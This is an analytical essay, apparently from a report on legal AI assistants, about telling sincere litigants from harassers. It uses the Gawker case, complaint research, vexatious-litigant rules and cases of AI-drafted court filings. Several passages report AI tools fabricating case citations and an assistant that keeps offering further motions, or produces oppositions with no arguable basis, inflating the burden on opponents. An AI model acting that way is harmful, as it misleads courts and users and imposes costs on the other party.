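The best-known modern lawsuit with a hostile purpose is the one that closed Gawker Media, a New York publisher of news and gossip websites. In 2007 Gawker published an article outing the technology investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, as gay. In 2012 it posted an edited video of Terry Bollea, the wrestler known as Hulk Hogan, having sex with a friend's wife. Bollea, who said he had not known he was being filmed, sued for invasion of privacy. In March 2016 a Florida jury found Gawker liable for $115 million in compensation and $15 million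 in punitive damages, according to the bankruptcy judge Stuart Bernstein in *In re Gawker Media LLC* (2017). Gawker filed for bankruptcy protection that June.

Two months after the verdict, Kokalitcheva (2016), in *Investor Peter Thiel Rumored to Have Financed Hulk Hogan's Lawsuit Against Gawker*, relayed press reports that Thiel had agreed to pay Bollea's lawyers. Thiel confirmed this, and according to Time he had spent $10 million. He described the funding as "less about revenge and more about specific deterrence" (quoted in Bynum, 2025, *Hulk Hogan's sex-tape lawsuit had a lasting effect*). Specific deterrence means discouraging a particular wrongdoer from doing the same thing again. In a report on the later settlement, Fortune (2016) wrote that Thiel had also told an interviewer he was determined to bring Gawker down. The two statements are compatible because closing Gawker would also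 prevent it from outing anyone else.

If Thiel had typed that aim into an assistant, almost any detector of hostile purpose would have flagged it. Yet a jury accepted the claim he was funding, and Bollea, the injured plaintiff, had his own reasons to sue. He testified that the video had left him "completely humiliated", and his trial lawyer told Bynum that Bollea cried in court at the verdict.

Thiel also needed Bollea to win. The judgment forced Gawker into bankruptcy. If Bollea had lost, the company would have paid legal fees but stayed in business. If Thiel wanted the verdict to bring Gawker down, he was using the judgment itself to punish the company, far more severely than any deposit dispute could.

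One decision in the case fits that description less well. Bollea's side dropped a legal claim that Gawker's insurer would probably have covered, and Fortune (2016) suggested that Thiel's "apparent vendetta" might explain it. A plaintiff who mainly wants money usually wants an insurer involved, because insurers can pay. Dropping the insured claim makes more sense if the aim was to make Gawker itself bear the loss. Lawyers also drop claims to simplify a trial, so this isn't proof. Still, a choice to give up part of the likely recovery to hurt the opponent is better evidence of motive than Thiel's statements to newspapers.

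No appeal court reviewed the verdict, so it has less authority than its size suggests. Fortune reported that a number of analysts expected an appeal court to reverse or sharply reduce it, partly because two higher-court judges had already treated the publication as newsworthy and therefore protected speech. The parties settled for $31 million instead. The claim therefore remains arguable and far from baseless.

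No court decided whether Thiel had done anything wrong by funding Bollea's lawsuit, either. The administrator of Gawker's bankrupt estate wanted to investigate him for a possible "prima facie tort", a New York claim against someone who deliberately causes harm without justification through otherwise lawful acts. Thiel and Bollea's lawyers replied that Florida law, which does not recognise that tort, might govern, and that the administrator could not prove the malice New York law requires. Bernstein thought it too early to rule on those arguments and allowed some of the investigation. In 2018 Thiel gave up his attempt to buy what remained of Gawker in a deal that spared him the possible countersuit (Marinova, 2018, *Why Billionaire Peter Thiel Won't Buy Gawker*). Bernstein approved the settlement that May (DiNapoli, 2018, *Gawker site finds bidder after court approves settlement with billionaire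 Thiel*).

Samantha Barbas, a law professor who writes about press freedom, told Bynum that the case started a trend of people using libel and privacy suits as weapons against media organisations. She may be right, and a rich funder can back bad claims as easily as good ones. But an assistant that refused to help whenever someone wanted to destroy the defendant would have refused to help with Bollea's case.

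### Research on unusually persistent complainants

Thiel's motives are known because he gave interviews. For ordinary people with grievances, the closest evidence comes from *Unusually persistent complainants* (Lester, Wilson and colleagues, 2004), a study by Australian researchers, most of them in forensic psychiatry. They asked experienced staff at six ombudsmen's offices, which handle complaints that other bodies have failed to resolve, to pick out unusually persistent complainants from their closed files. For each one, the staff also chose a comparison case, the next closed file on the register from someone of the same sex and roughly the same age with a broadly similar complaint. Staff filled in the same questionnaire for both, and the researchers got back 96 valid questionnaires, covering 52 persistent complainants and 44 comparison cases.

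The persistent complainants stayed involved for an average of 35 months, compared with about 8 for the others, and 60% of them sent more than ten letters, compared with 9% of the others. The two groups also made different demands and wrote differently.

| Feature reported by staff | Persistent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sought compensation | 61% | 58% |
| Sought acknowledgement of mistreatment and an apology | 67% | 32% |
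| Sought retribution, usually someone's dismissal or prosecution | 43% | 11% |
| Demanded harsher revenge, such as public humiliation | 14% | 0% |
| Insisted on a "day in court" | 25% | 4% |
| Misused legal terms | 42% | 2% |
| Asked rhetorical questions in writing | 56% | 7% |
| Used three or more forms of emphasis, such as capitals and underlining | 57% | 11% |
| Made threats by phone or in person | 52% | 0% |
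| Described failure as a disaster | 81% | 9% |

A demand for retribution was about four times as common among the persistent complainants, so it is a sign of persistence. But it is a poor way to identify them, because more than half made no such demand and about one ordinary complainant in nine did. In a later article, *Vexatious Litigants and Unusually Persistent Complainants and Petitioners*, Mullen and Lester (2006) give the agencies' estimate that such people are a fraction of 1% of complainants. At that rate, most people who demand retribution, such as the sacking of an official, are ordinary complainants.

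Persistence is also different from harassing intent. The persistent complainants wanted compensation about as often as the others did. Staff reported that four in five of the persistent complainants saw failure as a disaster, and 29% had seriously damaged their own finances in pursuing the complaint, compared with 7% of the others. A harasser who cares only about burdening an opponent has no reason to dread losing. Most of these people seem to have worn out the ombudsmen's staff because they cared far too much about winning. A few may have wanted both to win and to make officials suffer, but Lester and colleagues did not measure that wish separately.

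Staff reported threats only from the persistent group, and some were chilling, such as "I know where you live". Mullen and Lester add that the threats were rarely outbursts. Usually the complainant threatened to do something unless the agency gave way by a certain date. A user who drafts such a message wants to frighten someone into giving in, and an assistant should not help write it, however good the user's claim is.

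The study's method probably exaggerates how well its features separate the two groups. The staff who chose the difficult cases also answered the questions about them, so they knew which group each person belonged to. An officer who has dreaded someone's calls for years may well remember his letters as harder to follow than they were. The researchers built the questionnaire partly from discussions with complaints officers and from older psychiatric descriptions of such people, so it asked about features staff already associated with them. The sample was also small, so the estimates are imprecise. Lester and colleagues put the odds of misusing legal terms about 31 times higher in the persistent group, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 4 and 246.

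All the complaints also went to ombudsmen. A defendant can't ignore a lawsuit the way an ombudsman's office can ignore a rambling letter. Nobody interviewed the complainants, so all the information about their motives comes from the people they complained to.

### Persistence as illness

Psychiatrists once diagnosed some of these people with "querulous paranoia", a delusional condition of endless complaint. Mullen and Lester prefer to describe a pattern of behaviour that may or may not come from a mental disorder. They call behaviour querulous when someone pursues a personal grievance so persistently that he wrecks his own life and disrupts the bodies trying to resolve it. One of their patients began by complaining about minor but real irregularities that his bank had made in his mortgage documents. Over about four years he complained to one agency after another, stopped paying the mortgage,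 lost his business and his marriage, and finally made bomb threats against courts and banks. He believed he was exposing corruption that threatened the national economy.

Mullen and Lester's most useful distinction for a lawsuit is between difficult and querulous people. Difficult people feel victimised, distrust everyone and are exhausting to deal with, but will eventually take the best deal they can get. Querulous people also need retribution and personal vindication, and regard any compromise as a humiliating defeat. Neither group necessarily wants to harm the opponent through the legal process itself. But a user's willingness to settle is good evidence against harassing intent, even if every message the user sends is furious.

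Mullen and Lester exclude social reformers who use complaints and lawsuits to advance a public cause, and say that doubtful cases should get the benefit of the doubt. They illustrate this with a Finnish television salesman who reported in 1977 that his employer and a large manufacturer were evading tax and selling goods on the black market. The authorities didn't believe him. When he tried to publicise his allegations, they detained him and committed him for compulsory treatment with a diagnosis of querulous paranoia. The allegations turned out to be true. Mullen and Lester write that whistle-blowers also tend to collect new grievances, often because people really are conspiring against them.

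In a letter to the journal that published the earlier study, *In defence of complainants*, Pal (2004) objected that nobody had independently checked whether the complaints had merit. She argued that writing and calling many times may be a normal reaction to a slow and defensive bureaucracy, and that authorities could use a psychiatric label to silence their critics. The objection about merit is sound. Even the staff judged that only 31% of the persistent complainants had suffered no substantial loss, so most had something real to complain about.

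Pal is less convincing when she says that the researchers ignored how officials had behaved. The researchers asked whether the body that first received the complaint had been slow, hostile or dismissive, and found no significant difference between the groups. Staff thought that only about half of the complaints in each group had received a reasonable response at first. But these answers also came from complaints staff, as Lester and colleagues acknowledge, and the complainants might have answered differently. Pal's description of persistence as normal does not cover threats against an officer's family.

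Lester and colleagues thought that agencies could spot many persistent complainants early, but called this ability "worse than useless" without an effective way to help them, because it would then only stigmatise people. An assistant has even less excuse for guessing at a diagnosis, since it has no means of making one, and a mentally ill user may have a good claim for an $1,800 deposit.

### What remains after the assistant tidies the draft

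Many of the features in Mullen and Lester's study are visible on the page, such as odd formatting, several colours of highlighter, notes in the margins, misused technical terms, and writers who refer to themselves in the third person. A judge or clerk who reads such a complaint gets some early warning, fair or not. If the same person asks an AI assistant to draft it, the complaint looks like any other plaintiff's. The capitals and rhetorical questions disappear, the legal terms are usually in the right places, and the demand that the landlord go to prison may become a request for punitive damages.

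The assistant still has the user's own words, so it may have more evidence of his state of mind than the judge ever will. But Lester and colleagues studied complaints to officials, and people write to a chatbot differently. Capitals and repeated question marks are common in hasty typing. A user pastes in forty pages because the assistant needs the documents, and he misuses legal terms because he has no lawyer. An assistant that treated these habits as warning signs would mostly be measuring education, typing style and distress.

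The user's demands carry over to a chat better than his style does. If a tenant wants the landlord jailed over a carpet, the assistant can say that a civil court won't do that and ask what else would put things right. Lester and colleagues similarly suggested that ombudsmen explain at the outset what a complaint can and cannot achieve. A sincere user may then settle on a realistic remedy, but a harasser may learn from the same answer to ask for that remedy too, in which case their drafts will again match.

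### Wording that would be strong evidence

A user shows harassing intent most clearly when he says he is turning down the remedy in order to burden his opponent. A tenant might say, "He's offered the whole $1,800, but I'd rather keep this going so he has to keep paying his lawyer." The landlord has already agreed to everything the tenant could reasonably expect from a judge. A preference for delay can be just as clear, as when a user who doesn't need more time wants a hearing postponed because the landlord can't sell the building while the case is open.

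Refusing a full offer is much weaker evidence of harassing intent when the reason is unknown. A tenant may want a public ruling that will help her neighbours, or an apology, or may not trust the landlord to pay. Indifference to losing is also much weaker evidence without the reason. A user who says "I don't care if I lose, I just want a judge to hear what he did" is expressing a wish for vindication, and a quarter of the persistent complainants in the Australian study insisted on their day in court. A user who says "I don't care if I lose, as long as it costs him more than it costs me" is expressing harassing intent, because he wants the landlord to suffer the expense.

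Threats to make a case expensive fall in between when the user still wants to be paid. "If I keep filing, he'll have to settle" describes pressure, which every lawsuit involves to some degree. A tenant who would stop once she was paid her $1,800 wants the remedy, though she may still be planning motions that would violate Rule 11(b). If she demands $20,000 to drop the case, that amount has little to do with the deposit, and the landlord would be paying to escape the proceedings.

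People also say things they don't mean, especially in disputes with landlords or former spouses. A statement about the opponent's costs is stronger evidence of harassing intent when it explains the user's request. Suppose a tenant says he hopes the case ruins his landlord, then asks for a clear complaint with a text message attached as evidence. He would need the same document if he wanted only his deposit. But if he asks for six motions, says he expects the judge to deny them all, and explains that the landlord's lawyer charges by the hour, the motions' only purpose is to increase the landlord's legal bill.

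## What do repeated suits and heavy filing against one opponent show?

The tenant who asks for six motions he expects to lose has explained their purpose. Most people who file a lot never explain why, so a judge or an assistant has to decide what the filings themselves show. Legislatures and courts have written rules for this, some of which use numbers based on defeats rather than filings.

### What the numerical rules count

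Under section 391 of California's Code of Civil Procedure (reproduced on FindLaw), a person is a vexatious litigant if he has lost at least five cases in the past seven years while representing himself. A case also counts if he left it pending for two years without good reason and without a trial or hearing. Small claims cases do not count, so a tenant could lose many deposit suits there without meeting the rule. Cases the plaintiff drops can count because they still burdened the courts and the defendant, according to a California ruling on the legal research site Trellis.

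The five lost cases can be against five different people, so the count does not measure harassment of one opponent. Section 391 has four other grounds, none of which requires a fixed number of cases:

- repeatedly trying to relitigate a decided claim or issue against the same defendant
- repeatedly filing motions or other papers without merit in a case, making unnecessary demands for evidence, or using other tactics that are frivolous or meant only to cause delay
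- having already been declared vexatious by a court in a case based on substantially the same facts
- bringing a meritless suit that harasses or intimidates someone whom a domestic violence restraining order protects from the plaintiff

One suit is enough for the last ground. Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 391.1* explains that only the protected person can raise this ground, and that she pays no filing fee for the motion. On any of the grounds, a defendant can ask the judge to make the plaintiff post security, a guarantee that he will pay the defendant's legal expenses, but must also show that the plaintiff has no reasonable probability of winning. A man who has lost five cases can therefore bring a sixth without posting security if he has a reasonable probability of winning it.

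English judges count only claims and applications that are totally without merit, not every loss. When a judge dismisses one, the order must record that it was totally without merit, and the judge must consider a civil restraint order, the English form of filing restriction. The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 3C* sets out three levels of order. The second requires someone to have "persistently" made such filings. The direction doesn't give a number, but a High Court judge held that this means at least three claims or applications, according to New Law Journal's *Practice* (2017).

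| Order | What leads to it | What then needs a judge's permission |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Two or more applications totally without merit | Further applications in the same case |
| Extended | At least three claims or applications totally without merit, made persistently | Claims and applications connected with the same matter, for up to three years at a time |
| General | Persistent filing that an extended order would not be enough to stop | Any claim or application in the courts that the order covers, for up to three years at a time |

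If the person files without permission, the court automatically dismisses the filing and the opponent does not have to respond, which removes the burden a harasser wants to impose.

A record of weak claims can make someone a vexatious litigant in California without exposing her to a restraint order in England. If the tenant with one text message sued outside small claims and lost because the landlord produced photographs, the loss would count as one of California's five. It would not count toward a restraint order in England, because the text message gave her claim a rational basis.

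Both rules depend on how earlier cases ended, which a user may not mention. A user who says "I've taken him to court four times" may have won all four. A user who dropped a case may not think of it as a loss, and one whose application was found totally without merit may say only that the judge wouldn't listen. Without the court orders, an assistant can count only filings, so it can ask to see them. In England, the orders should record any finding that an application was totally without merit.

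### Three suits against one landlord

People have many ordinary reasons to go to court more than once against the same opponent:

- They have a continuing relationship with a landlord, employer or local council, which breaks several obligations over time.
- A court rejected the first attempt because of a defect that the plaintiff could fix.
- The opponent lost but will not pay, so the plaintiff has to return to enforce the judgment.
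- Different agencies deal with different parts of the dispute, such as unpaid wages and discrimination.
- Circumstances have changed, as when a parent's new working hours make the old custody schedule impossible.

Suppose a tenant sues her landlord in February to get back $700 of her rent because he left her without heating for five weeks. In August she sues him again for throwing away her $400 bicycle when he cleared out a storage room. She moves out in the autumn, he keeps her $1,800 deposit, and in January she sues him for that. The court's records now list three suits against him in eleven months.

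She could not have combined the three suits, because when she filed the first, the bicycle was still in the storage room and the landlord was still entitled to hold the deposit. Each suit concerns a different breach, and each time she asks for roughly what she lost. If she wins the first, settles the second and loses the third, she is far below California's threshold. Even if she loses all three, the number of suits may reflect how often the landlord breaks his obligations. He may still feel harassed, since he has had to answer three complaints in less than a year.

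Now suppose all three suits are about the heating. She sues for breach of the lease and loses, then sues for negligence over the same five weeks, and then for fraud. The number of suits and the opponent are the same as before, but nothing new has happened to her. An assistant can tell these histories apart by asking when each event happened and whether she had already sued by then. The second history is relitigation, which can also have innocent explanations.

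### Former partners who keep filing

A new reason for each filing is less reassuring when one former partner has abused the other. Suppose a man's ex-wife has a protection order against him. In March he asks to change the parenting schedule, and in April he accuses her of breaching it. In May he sues her for defamation over what she told the police, and in June he demands her phone records. Each filing concerns something different, so he would pass the test that cleared the tenant. But whether he wins or loses, each one also forces his ex-wife to pay a lawyer, read what he has written and perhaps sit in a room with him, which gives him contact with her if he wants it.

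A Washington State law, *Abusive Litigation*, has addressed this situation since January 2021. In the law's opening findings, legislators wrote that abusers use court proceedings to regain control over a partner long after the relationship has ended. The law covers defamation and contract suits as well as family cases, and it applies to single motions and demands for evidence as well as whole lawsuits.

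WomensLaw's *Am I eligible to request an order restricting abusive litigation?* describes the requirements for such an order. The judge must first find that the parties are or were intimate partners, which includes people who have dated or have a child together. A court must already have found that the person filing committed domestic violence against the other party. The judge then considers whether the filer's main purpose is to harass, intimidate or maintain contact with the other party. The litigation must also lack a reasonable legal basis, lack supporting evidence, or raise an issue that the filer has already lost elsewhere.

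The pattern of litigation helps to prove the purpose. The judge presumes a bad purpose, unless the person filing rebuts it, if any of these is true:

- The same parties have litigated substantially the same issues within the past five years.
- Within that time, a court dismissed those issues on the merits or with prejudice.
- Within the past ten years, a court penalised him for frivolous or bad-faith filings against the same opponent.
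- A court in another district found that he had engaged in similar abuse and restricted his filings.

The first presumption applies whether or not he lost. On its own, it would cover many parents who have argued about custody twice in five years. It is acceptable because it applies only after a finding of domestic violence, and because a sound motion remains lawful whatever the judge presumes about its purpose. If the man in the example has new working hours, the judge could allow his request to change the schedule and still dismiss a defamation suit that had no evidence. If the judge finds the litigation abusive, he must also pay his ex-wife's costs and lawyer's fees, and he needs permission to file against her for the next four to six years.

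An assistant could ask these questions in the same order, but it often wouldn't know the answers to the first ones. A man rarely volunteers that a court found him violent. The partner who files most may also be the victim, because she has to enforce child support, renew the protection order and answer his motions. Each partner may describe the other as the abuser. An uploaded protection order would show which of them the court restrained, but many victims never obtain one. Washington's test avoids guessing which partner is the abuser, but it leaves those victims out.

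### Two cases of heavy filing

A person can also wear down an opponent within one case. In *Absurd AI-Powered Lawsuits Are Causing Chaos in Courts*, Dupré describes a married couple in Florida who fell a few hundred dollars behind on fees to their homeowners' association in early 2025. They sued the association without a lawyer, arguing that a state law made it illegal to collect the fees, and used AI to draft their papers.

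Within weeks they were alleging that the association and its lawyers had joined a conspiracy to defraud homeowners, in breach of a federal law meant to fight organised crime. A lawyer in the case said that they came to file five, ten or twelve documents a day, "all sort of doing the same thing". They demanded immediate judgment and penalties against all the lawyers, filed complaints asking for individual lawyers to lose their licences, and claimed to have told the FBI. The judge eventually dismissed their allegations with prejudice.

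The burden was obvious, but the motive is harder to work out. The couple had paid about as much to file the complaint as they owed in fees, so winning would have saved them little unless they expected to recover their costs or escape future fees too. They may have sued out of spite or on principle. But they kept demanding a judgment, which someone who only wanted the case to drag on would not do. When one of the law firms asked for their AI prompts, they refused because they were building a "proprietary" system for analysing Florida law and hoped to turn it into a business. This suggests that they believed in their arguments. Dupré's account comes from an anonymous opposing lawyer, so the couple's own explanation is missing.

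The Canadian case has a fuller record. *Federal Court bars vexatious litigant over numerous proceedings, AI submissions* (Khan, April 10, 2026) reported that Munchang Choi, who represented himself, could no longer start or continue cases in Canada's Federal Court without permission. Choi was a marine surveyor whom Lloyd's Register Canada had dismissed in March 2023. Canadian Lawyer's *Lloyd's Register Canada Ltd. v. Choi* lists complaints about his discipline and dismissal before nine courts, tribunals and agencies in Canada, the United States and Britain. He also complained unsuccessfully about the company's lawyers and brought cases against others over unrelated matters.

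Justice Grammond applied section 40 of Canada's *Federal Courts Act* (2003), which covers people who persistently start vexatious proceedings or conduct even a single proceeding vexatiously. He did so because Choi had repeatedly litigated the dismissal, lost every claim decided on its merits, made complaints against lawyers, and disregarded court rules.

Some of the repetition has an innocent explanation. A dismissed worker in Canada may have to take injury, wage and discrimination claims to separate agencies. Choi had also worked for related companies in Britain, so his claim there was not obviously absurd. Several complaints failed because they were late or because the tribunal lacked jurisdiction, and one agency ordered the company to pay him $6,838 in vacation pay. That award seems to conflict with Canadian Lawyer's statement that he lost every case decided on its merits.

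The order is still easy to defend, because Choi kept bringing one dispute to new places after losing it, at a cost out of proportion to what was at stake. But those findings concern merit and effect. Choi had disclosed a serious depressive illness with psychotic features. Grammond doubted that a large costs award would change Choi's behaviour if it was linked to the illness, and he awarded the company $3,000. Concluding from the same history that Choi wanted to torment his former employer would go further than the judge's reasons require.

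### What volume means when a chatbot drafts

Filing ten motions in a small dispute used to show unusual determination, though not necessarily malice. Judge Wilson of Washington, speaking to Law360 about unrepresented litigants in general, mentioned ten motions in twenty minutes and added, "And so that's what they do." If ordinary litigants file that much, the number of motions no longer distinguishes a harasser from them.

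Suppose that before chatbots, 30% of harassers and 1% of sincere litigants filed ten or more motions in a small case. Heavy filing was then 30 times as common among harassers. If AI raises those shares to 60% and 12%, it is only five times as common among them. Heavy filing would be weaker evidence of harassing intent, even though more harassers do it, because many more sincere litigants do it too.

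A litigant may not notice how much he is demanding. McMillan's *AI Has No Moral Code* (2026) describes a dispute over a $25,000 fee in British Columbia, in which a company director without a lawyer sent notices asking each opponent to admit about 200 facts. The appeal court called that number entirely disproportionate. The director acknowledged using AI to prepare his submissions. He complained to the judges about the considerable effort the notices had taken him, which suggests that he considered them diligent work.

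The assistant can also increase the number of filings. In an order that Dupré quotes, a judge warned that an AI program asked to oppose a motion will probably produce an opposition even if there is no arguable basis for one. If an assistant ends each answer by offering to draft another motion and the user keeps accepting, the number of motions partly reflects the assistant's suggestions.

The volume of filings is still good evidence of their effect on the opponent. One lawyer told Dupré that a dispute had cost a client over $20,000, when it would once have cost about $2,000, because the opponent kept filing AI-generated motions. Sophia Ficarrotta, who represents victims of partner violence in Washington, said AI triples the paperwork she has to read and bill for. An assistant can tell a user that a tenth motion will probably annoy the judge and achieve nothing, without accusing him of harassment.

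Sending the same document repeatedly reveals more about intent than the number of filings does. Mondaq's *What Makes A Vexatious Litigant?* summarises *Wang v. Banton*, an Ontario car accident case in which the plaintiff sought the photo identification of an interpreter who had helped at a medical assessment. He emailed the same motion papers to the defendant's lawyer several times from different addresses, and secretly copied in law firms unconnected to the case. After he lost the motion and an appeal, he sought permission to appeal again. The judge restricted further motions and appeals because of the appeals and the volume of his messages. Someone worried that an email was lost might send it twice, but sending it repeatedly from several addresses does nothing to improve his chances of winning.

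### Better things to count

Losses are better evidence of harassing intent than filings, but AI drafting weakens this evidence too. Suppose a sincere person with weak claims has an 80% chance of losing each suit. If drafting takes so much work that she can file only two suits in seven years, she cannot reach California's threshold of five losses. If an assistant lets her file one a year, and the outcomes are independent, she has about an 85% chance of reaching it. One dispute can also produce several losses through appeals. According to Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move*, appeals by people who lost in lower courts or tribunals make up a high proportion of the recent rise in filings in Australia's Federal Court. England's count should remain more reliable, because a judge must find that each filing had no rational basis. But it will also rise if assistants draft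 hopeless applications for people who don't realize their applications are hopeless.

Repeating the same facts is more suspicious than suing the same opponent again, as the tenant's two histories show. The Federal Court of Appeal made a similar distinction in *Sandhu v. College of Immigration and Citizenship Consultants* (2026). Sandhu, a Canadian immigration consultant who had lost his licence, accused his regulator of forging signatures and raised the accusation in one proceeding after another. He argued on appeal that the lower court had counted his cases and ignored their merits. The appeal judges disagreed. The lower court had restricted him partly because he kept raising the forgery claim where it was irrelevant. It had left alone his pending challenge to the loss of his licence, where the claim might be relevant. An assistant could make the same distinction by helping with an accusation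 in the case where it is relevant and leaving it out of an unrelated motion.

When a litigant starts accusing the opponent's lawyers and the judges, the dispute will probably outlast any ruling, because he treats each person who decides against him as a new opponent. The Florida couple and Choi both did this. Another lawyer told Dupré that a woman who had lost a payment dispute years earlier reappeared in 2025 with a new theory, apparently AI-generated. By January 2026 she had sent the lawyer more than 300 accusatory emails, and she asked the state bar to take away his licence.

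This sign predicts persistence better than it reveals motive. Someone who sincerely believes he was cheated may conclude, like the querulous complainants Mullen and Lester describe, that everyone who rejects his claim is part of the fraud. Lawyers also sometimes lie or hide documents, and a complaint that identifies the document and the date deserves an ordinary answer. But a user who offers to withdraw the complaint once the lawyer stops representing the landlord is using the lawyer's licence as leverage.

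Continuing after a warning is stronger evidence because it rules out the most common innocent explanation, that the person didn't know. According to the UK government's guidance *Civil restraint orders*, judges usually make these orders when someone will not accept a refusal. But the strength of the evidence depends on what the warning was about. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$5K Sanctions for "Egregious, Repeated, and Ongoing" AI Hallucinations* (2026) reproduces a federal judge's ruling against a self-represented woman in Illinois. The judge had let pass an earlier brief of hers with at least 17 invented cases, quotations and statements. When a later motion contained 13 more, the judge fined her $5,000 for failing to check her law and facts.

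Choi had a similar warning. In 2024, a labour tribunal found that nearly all of the more than 30 decisions he cited were AI-generated, and told him he was responsible for the accuracy of his papers. In *Lloyd's Register Canada Ltd. v. Choi* (2025), an earlier order in the same litigation, a Federal Court judge removed another of his filings because it cited a case that did not exist. Choi said he had mistyped the citation of a real one. Both litigants kept doing something they knew was wrong or could easily have checked. But they gained nothing from a fake case that they would not have gained from a real one, so carelessness and misplaced trust in the tool explain their conduct at least as well as a wish to burden anyone.

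A warning about the burden itself is more useful. In 2025 another judge of Canada's Federal Court dismissed a man's second motion to reconsider an order that he claimed had no legal effect. The judge told him he could get a signed copy from the court's registry, explained how reconsideration differs from an appeal, and called the motion "abusive and vexatious". Someone who files the same motion again after an explanation like that can't easily plead ignorance, though he may still stubbornly refuse to believe the judge.

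If the tenant uploads an order like that and asks for another motion on the same ground, the assistant can ask what has changed since the judge ruled. A good answer would be that the landlord has just handed over a document, not that his lawyer will have to reply to the motion.

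## When is reopening a decided matter harassment, and when is it a lawful remedy?

Courts let the losing side challenge a decision, but only in certain ways and usually for a short time. A person who uses one of those ways is exercising a right, even if the opponent is tired of the dispute. Suing again instead will normally fail under the rules of preclusion, which stop people from relitigating what a court has already decided.

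Claim preclusion, or "res judicata", bars a second suit on the same claim between the same parties after a final judgment on the merits. In most American courts, a claim includes every legal theory that arises from the same events, even one the plaintiff never mentioned. The tenant who sued over five weeks without heating and lost cannot sue again over those weeks for negligence or fraud. The rule also applies to a plaintiff who wins. If she had won $400 and then realised she could have asked for $700, she could not sue for the other $300.

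Issue preclusion, or "collateral estoppel", covers a single question that the parties fought over and that the court had to answer to reach its judgment. Suppose a judge rejects a tenant's claim for her deposit because she burned the carpet. A year later she learns that the landlord has been telling other landlords about the burn, and she sues him for defamation. The claim is new, because he made the remarks after the first case, but she cannot argue again that she didn't burn the carpet. Truth is a defence to defamation, so she will lose. (Some states do not give small claims rulings this effect.)

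A settlement usually closes a claim as firmly as a judgment does. That was the obstacle to Dela Torre's motion to reopen, which led to Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI.

Neither kind of preclusion depends on motive. Preclusion is a defence, so the landlord normally has to raise it, and he may have to pay a lawyer to get rid of a case he has already won. That makes relitigation useful to a harasser. Sincere people also relitigate, because a tenant who has just learned about negligence may well think it gives her a new case.

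### The lawful ways back

The loser can appeal, usually within 30 days of the judgment in a federal civil case. She does not need new facts, but she must identify an error in the decision, not just repeat that she should have won.

She can also ask the same judge to reconsider. Rule 59(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows 28 days for a motion to change a judgment. Such a motion may succeed if the judge overlooked something important, the law has changed or new evidence has appeared.

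After a dismissal without prejudice, the plaintiff can refile if the time limit for suing has not run out. Laypeople can easily read "without prejudice" as an invitation to file the same complaint again, but if the court lacked jurisdiction the first time, that complaint will fail there again. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, a man named Menze had a fourth suit fail for lack of jurisdiction in January 2025, and the court also considered it frivolous. He did not appeal, and ten weeks later he filed a fifth suit about the same basic issue.

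Rule 60(b) lets a federal judge release someone from a final judgment on six grounds. Rule 60(c) requires the motion to be made within a reasonable time, and within one year at most for three of the grounds. A deposit case would normally be in state court, but many states have similar rules, sometimes with different deadlines.

| Ground under Rule 60(b) | What it could look like in a deposit case | Deadline |
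|---|---|---|
| (1) Mistake, inadvertence, surprise or excusable neglect | The tenant missed the hearing because she was in hospital. | Reasonable time, at most one year |
| (2) New evidence that reasonable diligence would not have uncovered in time | A former handyman sends her photographs of the burn, dated before she moved in. | Reasonable time, at most one year |
| (3) Fraud, misrepresentation or misconduct by the opponent | An email shows that the landlord faked the repair invoice. | Reasonable time, at most one year |
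| (4) A void judgment | The landlord won a default judgment for carpet damage without ever serving her with the papers. | Reasonable time |
| (5) A judgment that the loser has satisfied, that rests on a reversed judgment, or that it would no longer be fair to apply in future | She has paid what she owed under the judgment, but he is still trying to collect. | Reasonable time |
| (6) Any other reason that justifies relief | Something exceptional happened that none of the other grounds covers. | Reasonable time |

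Someone who has new evidence but waited 14 months cannot use the catch-all sixth ground of Rule 60(b) instead. A timely Rule 59(e) motion postpones the deadline for an appeal, but a Rule 60(b) motion does so only if it is filed within the 28 days allowed for a Rule 59(e) motion. Someone who files a Rule 60(b) motion on the 29th day and waits for a ruling before appealing will probably lose the right to appeal the original judgment.

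Some decisions are open to revision for years because they govern a continuing situation. A parent can ask a court to change a custody order if circumstances have changed substantially since the judge made it. A person denied disability benefits in 2024 may be able to apply again in 2026 if her condition has worsened. Neither request has to challenge the old decision, which may have been right when it was made.

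### Five questions for an assistant

An assistant can sort most requests to reopen a matter by asking five questions, preferably with the court's order in front of it:

1. **Was there a final decision?** If the case is still open, the user can usually raise the point there.
2. **On what ground?** A ruling on the merits, a dismissal with prejudice or a settlement normally closes the claim. A dismissal for a defect leaves it open once the user has fixed the defect.
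3. **What is new?** It could be a fact, a document, a change in the law or a change in the user's life. A new name for the same complaint does not count. For an appeal, the user needs an error instead.
4. **Is the deadline open?** The assistant needs the date of the judgment and the rules of that particular court.
5. **Has a court already refused this same route?** If so, the user needs to explain what has changed since the refusal, or appeal against it.

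Suppose a tenant who lost her deposit case writes, "I want it reopened because that man is a liar." The judge ruled against her on the merits four months ago. Since then, the handyman has sent her his photographs, which the landlord denied having when she asked for them before trial. She is within the one-year limit and has not tried to reopen the case before, so the assistant can help her draft a motion based on new evidence and perhaps on misrepresentation.

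A father writes that he is taking his ex-wife back to court over custody, "and this time I'm going to win." He lost two years ago, and the deadline to appeal passed long ago. But the judge limited his weeknights because he worked night shifts, and he now works days, so he can ask for a new schedule. The assistant should probably leave his complaints about the old hearing out of the motion.

The tenant from the heating case politely asks for a new complaint over the same five weeks, this time for fraud. A judge decided her claim on the merits eight months ago, and she did not appeal. Since then she has learned only that fraud is a possible legal theory. Claim preclusion bars her suit, though nothing in her request suggests that she knows this. She is politer than the father or the tenant with the photographs, but unlike them she has no lawful way to reopen her case.

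### Donald Sauve's second complaint

Donald Sauve, the 69-year-old Minnesota man who sued after his divorce, had trouble over whether his suit raised anything new. Thubron, in *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits*, writes that an earlier legal challenge of his had already failed as frivolous. Sauve's first complaint, which was handwritten, sought $275,000. After the federal court dismissed it for lack of jurisdiction, he could have appealed or looked for a court that could hear his claim.

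Instead he went back to the same court three months later with an AI-drafted complaint and 50 accompanying filings. They included a "Case Law Synthesis", a collection of precedents that supposedly supported him, but precedents about the merits of his grievance could not give the court jurisdiction. Court staff had to catalogue all of it, and Judge Patrick Schiltz had to rule on it.

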